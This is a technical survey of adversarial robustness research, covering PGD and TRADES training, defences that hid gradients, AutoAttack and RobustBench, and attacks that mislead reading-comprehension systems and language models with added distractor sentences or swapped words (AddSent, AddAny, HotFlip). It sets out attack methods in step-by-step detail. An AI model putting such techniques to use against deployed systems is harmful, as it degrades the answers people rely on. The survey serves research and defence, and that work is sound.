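Each run of the attack starts from a random point in the ball. When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Each parameter update therefore needed eight gradient calculations, seven for the attack and one for the update itself, which is about eight times the computation of ordinary training.

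### One hundred thousand restarts

A network's loss has many local maxima within the ball, and PGD may stop at a poor one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers. These losses were much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

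The runs had found different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power. The experiment is good evidence that restarting PGD gains little on those images. They acknowledge that it can't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss. A cube in 3,072 dimensions has 2^3072 corners, so 100,000 runs visit very few regions of it.

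### Training at the worst point found

Once PGD has found a damaging change, the training step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered image, just as it would for an ordinary training example. But the worst change depends on θ, so it isn't obvious that this step reduces the maximum loss over the ball.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, addresses this. Let φ(θ) = max_δ g(θ, δ), where g is the loss on one image. If g has a continuous gradient with respect to θ and a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

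∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with the worst perturbation held fixed. For example, let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g over δ. The maximum is at δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 3 is 3. Holding δ at 3 and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 3. The two slopes agree because g is flat in δ at its maximum, so the shift in the best δ has no first-order effect.

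Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units aren't differentiable at zero, which Mądry and colleagues reasonably dismiss because training almost never lands exactly on that point. PGD also finds only local maxima. They reply that the theorem still applies to the part of the ball where the local maximum is the highest point, so training makes progress against the attacks in that part.

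Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximizer reduces φ, but this is false when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer, and a step against the gradient at δ = 1 moves θ below zero, which raises φ. Their proof shows that φ rises along the gradient, but with ties it can rise in the opposite direction too. Near-ties may be common in practice, since the restarts found many distinct maxima with similar losses. The better evidence for the method is that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training.

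### The effect of network size

A robust classifier may need a more complicated decision boundary, because separating the cubes around data points is harder than separating the points themselves. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small convolutional network. When trained on PGD examples, the smallest versions gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify unaltered digits.

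The table compares two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard residual network and one with layers ten times as wide. It gives their accuracy after three kinds of training, with attacks at a radius of 8/255.

| Network | Training images | Unaltered test images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | One-step attack | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
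| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on one-step examples were more accurate on images altered by the one-step attack than on unaltered ones, but they misclassified every image attacked with PGD. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognize them and infer the label from them, a failure known as label leaking. Mądry and colleagues found the one-step attack adequate only at small radii, where the loss is nearly linear. Later work showed that careful use of a random starting point can make it work at a radius of 8/255. *Fast is better than free* (2020) trained a network this way that classifies 43.21% of images correctly under the stronger attacks described below.

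Width helped the PGD-trained network mostly on unaltered images, where accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points. Accuracy under attack rose by only 2.1.

### Accuracy under attack in 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained their main MNIST network at an l_∞ radius of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, 93.2% after one run of 40-step PGD and 89.3% after 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. The wide CIFAR-10 network was trained at a radius of 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered images to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Attacks transferred from independently trained copies were weaker, leaving accuracy of at least 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

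These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the MNIST ones fall as the attacker searches harder. Mądry and colleagues released their code and set a public challenge to invite stronger attacks.

The MNIST result depends heavily on the simplicity of the images. Only three of the 32 filters in the trained network's first layer were active, and each used a single nonzero weight. The layer thus computed max(0, ax − b) for each pixel, which sets a dark pixel to zero even if an attacker has brightened it slightly. This works when pixels are either ink or background, but it would discard most of the detail in a photograph. The thresholds alone don't explain the robustness, because when Mądry and colleagues built them into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

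### TRADES and the difference between two predictions

PGD training compares the prediction on the altered image with the correct label. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) separates two reasons why that prediction might be wrong. The model may misclassify the original image, or it may classify the original correctly but some permitted change moves it across the decision boundary. The robust error is the share of images in the first group plus the share in the second.

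Their method, TRADES, gives each source of error its own term. For a model f that outputs class probabilities, it minimizes the average of

CE(f(x), y) + β max_{x′ ∈ B(x)} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

The cross-entropy CE is the usual classification loss, computed here on the unaltered image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The attack searches for the altered image x′ whose prediction differs most from the original prediction. A larger β puts more weight on keeping the two predictions close, but somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

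Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.6 after it. The PGD training loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, and does not depend on the 0.9. The TRADES loss is 0.11 + 0.23β, where the β term penalizes the change in the prediction. With β = 6, a common choice, the loss is about 1.46, and nearly all of it comes from that term.

If a model misclassifies an image and gives the same class probabilities throughout the ball around it, the second term of TRADES is zero, and only the first term pushes the model towards the correct class. PGD training instead pushes the model towards the correct class at the perturbed image. The second term of TRADES doesn't depend on the label, so training can also apply it to unlabelled images.

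On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, the TRADES network has a robust accuracy of 53.08% on CIFAR-10, against 44.04% for a network by Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is lower, at 84.92% against 87.14%. The loss function may not account for all of the gain in robustness, since Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that PGD training does about as well as TRADES if it stops before the network overfits. Their entry reaches 53.42%, though with a larger network.

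### How defences hid their gradients

Some early claims of robustness could not have been true. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban that reported 70% accuracy at an l_∞ radius of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so it can be robust on at most one class. The 70% figure came from testing only against the fast gradient sign method.

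Other claims failed because the defence disabled the attack without removing the errors. Defensive distillation trains a network with its class scores divided by a large number, the temperature, and then runs it without the division, which makes the scores very large. If the correct class scores 120 higher than the others, the other classes have a combined probability of around 10^−52, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow.

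Carlini and Wagner (2017) avoided this problem by basing their attack on the differences between class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Those differences still respond to every pixel. The attack defeated defensive distillation, and Mądry and colleagues included a version of it in their tests. That version reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.8%, close to the result for PGD.

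Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same weakness, which they called obfuscated gradients, in many newer defences. Seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on it, and their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some of the defences rounded pixel values or used other steps whose derivative is zero or undefined. To attack these, one runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation, for example by treating the rounding step as if it left its input unchanged. Other defences altered their inputs at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

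A black-box attack that works better than a white-box attack is a warning sign of hidden gradients, since an attacker who knows more should do at least as well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues does not show this sign, since its accuracy is 45.8% under white-box attack and 64.2% under transferred black-box attacks.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, reviews two recent cases of this problem. Kassis and colleagues found that defences which clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, fail once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and takes enough random samples. Li and colleagues found that even TRADES can hide gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and β.

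*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a final layer that assigns an image to the nearest class prototype. The prototypes depend partly on the network's own predictions for the current batch, which a small change to an image can alter abruptly. Wang acknowledges that standard gradient attacks would therefore overstate the layer's robustness. To test it more thoroughly, Wang designed an attack that finds perturbations on several related models with usable gradients, including the original classifier, and combines them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

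### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Part of the difficulty was that researchers chose the attacks, step sizes and number of steps for testing their own defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that asks researchers to design attacks for the particular defence, use several different kinds and check that each has converged. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, automates much of this. It has no settings to tune and consists of four attacks:

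- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD reduces its own step size when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss based on ratios of class scores.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, also aimed at specific classes, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

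An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it withstands all four attacks. In its basic form, the ratio loss used by the second attack divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12, 10 and 7, with the correct class first, the ratio is 2/5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so defensive distillation can't hide gradients from this loss by enlarging the scores. The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding them doesn't stop it.

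Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and obtained a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. PGD training held up much better than most defences of its time. On RobustBench, the network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two percentage points below the 45.8% in their paper.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model it lists. Its maintainers regard attacks tailored to each defence as valuable but too slow and impossible to standardize, so they instead require each model to have usable gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. These rules exclude many of the designs that make AutoAttack unreliable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in *RobustBench*, also invite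 outside researchers to submit stronger attacks, to discourage defences tuned to AutoAttack. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

For most entries, that lowest figure is the AutoAttack result or within a tenth of a point of it. The exceptions mostly have unusual components. A network in which only the most active units pass on a signal scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. Another, built around a differential equation, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on images altered to fool the model it was based on.

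MeanSparse, a more recent example, adds an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, this appeared to raise the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench gives 42.66% for the original model and 44.78% for the MeanSparse version. The stronger attack reduced the MeanSparse figure to 42.25%, so the apparent gains on both datasets came from testing with weaker attacks.

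AutoAttack can also miss errors in models without such components. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack by Guo and colleagues, which found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, published in September 2026, still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

RobustBench also lists one model with a proof of robustness. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

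### The best current scores

As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at an l_∞ radius of 8/255 was 73.71%. The model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), had a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Two earlier papers help explain the progress since TRADES. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) trained the same large network with and without extra photographs, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model. In the table, WideResNet-70-16 is a residual network with 70 layers that are 16 times the standard width.

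| CIFAR-10 model | Network | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
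| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The largest clear gain came from more training data. With the network unchanged, additional photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those without resisting attacks on new ones. Generated images make this overfitting harder, and the best model trained on 6,000 generated images for every original one.

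Enlarging the network helps less, and the benefit shrinks as networks grow. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained several networks with a million generated images. Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 60.73% to 64.20%, but the deeper WideResNet-106-16 reached only 64.58%.

Two papers from 2026 give figures for CIFAR-10 that are lower than the record. Talluri treats 70.69% as the state of the art, but the model with that score ranks fifth on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a range of 27% to 64% in a figure caption but reports 75.28% for MeanSparse in the text, its score before the stronger attack.

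For ImageNet, the best model in Bunzel's comparison has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. The radius is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, so its robust accuracy is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 results. This model also uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may fall under the kind of attack that removed the method's gains on the smaller datasets. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so progress on this benchmark has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting to it.

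### The cost in clean accuracy

The two-measurement example from the account of non-robust features shows why making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The second measurement separates the classes better than the first, but its averages for the two classes are only 0.2 apart. The most accurate classifier uses both measurements and is right 98.7% of the time, but its accuracy falls to 7.6% if an attacker can move each measurement by 0.2. The best defence is to ignore the second measurement, because a shift of 0.2 can make either class look like the other. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84.1% of the time without an attack and 78.8% of the time with one.

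Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models to measure how much robust training reduces it. The last column of the table compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture.

| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
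| CIFAR-10, l_∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, l_∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The gap is smallest for the l_2 ball of radius 0.5, which is also the weakest requirement. The corners of the l_∞ cube of radius 8/255 are more than three times that far from the original image in l_2 distance. The gap is largest for CIFAR-100, which has more classes that are harder to tell apart.

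About half of these comparisons use an ordinary model with a related architecture, because nobody had published the accuracy of one with the same architecture. If only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-10 gap for the l_∞ ball changes only slightly, to −7.92 points, but the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to −13.96. Many of the robust models also trained on images that the ordinary models lacked, so the gaps may understate how much robust training itself lowers accuracy.

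Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) in which it is inherent, and a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues arguing that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two. The leaderboard suggests that much of the early drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from too little data and small networks, since clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% while robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points. Clean accuracy is still 5.8 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50%.

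Some of the most accurate robust systems combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, which mixes their outputs, has an accuracy of 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack. Compared with the most robust single network, it is 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images but 4 points less accurate under attack.

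## Fooling reading comprehension by adding a misleading sentence

Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas faint noise does not change an image's correct label, so Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, rejected paraphrasing as the equivalent of image noise. Instead, they added a misleading sentence to the end of the passage. Their attack replaces no words in the original passage, although researchers often group it with synonym attacks. Jia was also the first author of a separate 2019 paper on certified robustness to word substitutions.

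The passages came from SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. The usual measure, the F1 score, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and a model answers "quarterback John Elway", 2/3 of the model's words are correct and it has included all of the correct answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of 2/3 and 1, which is 0.8, or 80 on a scale of 100. The best system at the time scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

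One SQuAD question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in its paragraph is John Elway. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the paragraph. BiDAF, a leading system, then changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

### How AddSent writes the sentence

Jia and Liang named their main attack AddSent. They illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

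1. The program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in a table of word embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a fixed list that covers 26 types. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognize as a person, place or organization, and for that type the list gives "Central Park".
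3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar. Three more reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

Up to five approved sentences remain for each question. AddSent tries them all on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds one of them at random without querying the model.

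### How AddAny searches for words

AddAny adds a sequence of ten words that need not be grammatical. It starts with common English words chosen at random and visits the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, then keeps the one that most reduces the model's expected F1. This is the average F1 score of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. AddAny uses this average because the score of the top answer alone often stays the same when a single word changes.

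The search makes up to six passes, adds four new random starting points after the third, and stops once the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one. It can take thousands of queries per question and requires the model's output probabilities, but not its gradients. AddCommon runs the same search but excludes the question's words from the candidates.

### What the added sentences did to models and people

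Jia and Liang developed the attacks on four systems and then ran AddSent on twelve others. The table gives average F1 scores on 1,000 questions. The AddOneSent averages for models are calculated from the individual scores.

| Added text | Four main systems | All sixteen systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
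| AddCommon | 46.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

People lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but much of this drop came from how AddSent selects its sentences. Each question had up to five versions, each answered by a different group of three people, and only the worst result counted. If each group has a 5% chance of a careless mistake, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five groups makes one, even if the added sentences mislead nobody. AddOneSent avoids this problem by using only one version of each question. Under AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost 28.8.

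When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main systems took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled BiDAF and found only one that arguably answered the question, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

AddSent's sentences transferred well between systems. Those chosen to fool one of the four main systems left the other three with scores between 32 and 40. AddAny's word strings left them with scores between 25 and 61, so the strings depended more on quirks of the system under attack. The systems seem to have looked for the sentence that shared the most words with the question. BiDAF resisted AddSent more often when the original paragraph repeated four consecutive words of the question, and when the question was short, so that changing one word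 made a large difference.

### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang attribute the weakness of image classifiers to oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer even though the meaning has not changed. Their attack exploits overstability, where a model keeps its answer despite a change in meaning. They contrast "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence that says Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words, so a model that relies on shared words will accept either as the answer to a question about Tesla.

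The terms can be confusing because AddSent changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, so its outputs still count as adversarial examples. The model is overstable in how it compares the added sentence with the question, treating a statement about NBC as if it were about ABC.

Training over a perturbation set corrects only oversensitivity, because it rewards the model for keeping its answer. A classifier that gave every input the same output would reduce the second term of TRADES to zero. If the set contains a change that alters the correct answer, training on it can make overstability worse, and testing on the same set won't reveal this.

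Jia and Liang did not test this, but the first step of AddSent shows how it could happen. The program picks the nearest word vector to change a question's meaning, while word-substitution attacks search neighbouring vectors for words that preserve meaning. A perturbation set built from distance alone could therefore contain both "ABC" and "NBC". Detecting the damage requires also testing with edits that should change the output. For machine translation, Jia and Liang suggest changing a sentence's meaning and looking for cases where the translation stays the same.

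### Retraining and its shortcuts

AddSent is too slow and expensive to supply new examples throughout training, so Jia and Liang ran only its first three steps, without the crowdworkers, once on each training question. They then trained BiDAF from scratch on both the original and altered data. BiDAF's score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on unaltered paragraphs barely changed.

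They then moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used a different list of fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage", for example. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the names on the old list. This resembles the label leaking seen in image networks trained on one-step attacks.

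Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both shortcuts. Their version, AddSentDiverse, inserts the sentence at a random place and draws each fake answer from the real answers to other training questions of the same type. They trained a stronger reading system on three datasets, and altered paragraphs made up 20% of the second and third.

| Training data | No added sentence | AddSent (end) | Beginning | Random place | Beginning, new fake answers |
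|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The position of the misleading sentence was the more important shortcut. When Wang and Bansal varied it but kept the fixed list of fake answers, the model still scored 73.65 on the last test. They also gave the model an input marking which words in the question had a synonym or antonym in the paragraph, which raised its AddSent score to 78.91 and restored almost all of its accuracy on unaltered paragraphs. Without the altered training data, this input made little difference.

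These gains are real, but every test in the table uses sentences generated with the same rules from an altered question, so the results don't show how the model would handle other kinds of misleading sentences.

### Added sentences and current language models

Today's strongest language models lose little average accuracy when someone adds unrelated text. Text that resembles the question or the evidence still causes many errors, though fewer in the best models. Researchers still use Adversarial SQuAD. For example, *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), which compares fine-tuning methods, includes AddSent, AddAny and later extensions. One of these extensions adds the sentence containing the answer, with the answer deleted. Most measurements on large models use other tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the falls in F1 above.

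The nearest parallel to AddOneSent is *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), in which Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues appended the same three sentences to many mathematics problems. One was advice to save 20% of one's earnings, one was a fact about how much cats sleep, and one was a question about whether the answer might be around 175. On 225 problems, at least one of the three caused DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, to make an error 4.5% of the time, compared with a baseline of 1.5%.

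That is only about ten problems, and the figure, like AddSent's, counts the worst of several attempts. Individually, the question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the cat fact left it unchanged. Rajeev and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the cat fact more than doubles a model's chance of a wrong answer.

Added text can greatly change a model's accuracy on individual questions without changing its average. If the text raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90% on one question and lowers it from 90% to 50% on another, the average stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. They also measured the average loss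 on the worst-affected tenth of questions, corrected for random variation. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, this loss was 10.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 26.2 for GPT-5.4.

Both models answered without extended reasoning. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning removed most of the gap between them, but some questions were still badly affected even at the highest setting. Different models also failed on different questions, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation between their failures was zero. AddSent's sentences, by contrast, had transferred well between systems, so Zhang and colleagues are probably measuring a different weakness.

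*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison close to the original experiment. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3 with no distractor, 85.0 with an unrelated document added, and 37.4 with a distractor that a language model had written to suit the question. Across eleven tests, Lee and colleagues report that such distractors lowered scores by 38.3%, but they use a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. With an ordinary average, their figures show a fall of 29%. They describe filtering out distractors that would help the model, whereas AddSent's crowdworkers removed sentences that contradicted the answer. Some of the fall may therefore come from text that made the question ambiguous.

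Distractors' resemblance to the evidence seems to matter more than their quantity. In a retrieval test with 50 distractors, *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy when none copied the wording of the evidence. Accuracy fell to 67% when one distractor copied the wording but changed the number in it, 33% when two did, and zero when all 50 did. Each figure comes from only 15 trials.

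Logic problems largely avoid ambiguity, because an added rule can be irrelevant by definition. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added rules that share terms with the premises but change no conclusion. Twenty such rules reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 76.7% to 50.4% and that of the newer Qwen3.5-27B from 97.2% to 87.9%. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort were less affected. On a simpler four-step deduction, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that most of the open-weight models tested were stable with 32 irrelevant rules. Some made no errors with 128, but the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules.

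Longer reasoning does not always help. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in prompts that also contained irrelevant probability statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less. The same models remained accurate on an older set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences. Reasoning did help in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because the invented words gave the model nothing to calculate with.

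Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five older open-weight models. In their example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin", while "The capital of France is Paris" raises it. So a similar sentence about something else can help when it shows what kind of answer to give and there is no passage to search. They traced part of the harm from unrelated sentences to about ten attention heads per model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Preventing those heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful context.

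## How word-substitution attacks choose and search for replacements

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the text rather than replacing words, because replacing a single word can reverse the text's meaning. Other researchers looked for replacements that preserve the meaning but still change the model's answer. Such an attack needs a list of candidate words for each position and a way to search the combinations, because there are too many to try them all.

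Gradient attacks on images don't carry over directly to text. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that image attacks change many pixels too slightly for viewers to notice, whereas readers can see every changed word. Replacing every word with a close neighbor in embedding space would also produce a badly formed sentence. And because a gradient step produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word, the attacker still has to choose a real one.

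### Following the gradient to a real word

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) described an early attack on a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model represented each of 10,000 dictionary words by a vector of 128 numbers. The attack selects a word in the review and computes the gradient, which is how the model's output changes with each of that word's numbers. Much like the fast gradient sign method, it uses only the gradient's signs. It looks for the dictionary word whose numbers differ from the current word's in the directions that best match a push toward the other label. It repeats this with other words until the label changes.

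The attack changed the model's answer on all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9 words out of 71. But the search did not require replacements to have a similar meaning or even the right part of speech, and Alzantot and colleagues describe the resulting texts as incoherent. If the new words change a review's sentiment, the model's new answer may be correct.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of every possible swap from one gradient. They represent a word as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in the text and 0 everywhere else. Replacing word a with word b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is

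∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

A network looks up a word's embedding by multiplying the word's one-hot vector by the embedding table, so the estimate equals (e_b − e_a)·g, where e_a is the original word's embedding, e_b is the replacement's, and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. Suppose g is (2, −1) and the embedding of "good" is (0.5, 0.2). Swapping in "nice", at (0.6, 0.1), has an estimated effect of 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3. Swapping in "terrific", at (0.9, 0.4), has an estimated effect of 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the attacker would choose "terrific".

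This estimate saves the attacker from running the model on every candidate, but it treats the loss as linear over the whole distance between two words, which can be much larger than the steps gradient attacks take on images. HotFlip uses a beam search to find several changes that work together. The search keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly altered texts and recomputes the gradient after each change.

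Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters, which rarely alters the meaning for a reader. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made their classifier label a news story about Soweto as science and technology. When they adapted the method to whole words, they kept replacements believable by requiring the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also excluded stop words, such as "the" and "of", and different forms of the same word. These constraints removed most of the successful attacks. With one or two swaps, the method could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 test sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

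### Separating synonyms from antonyms

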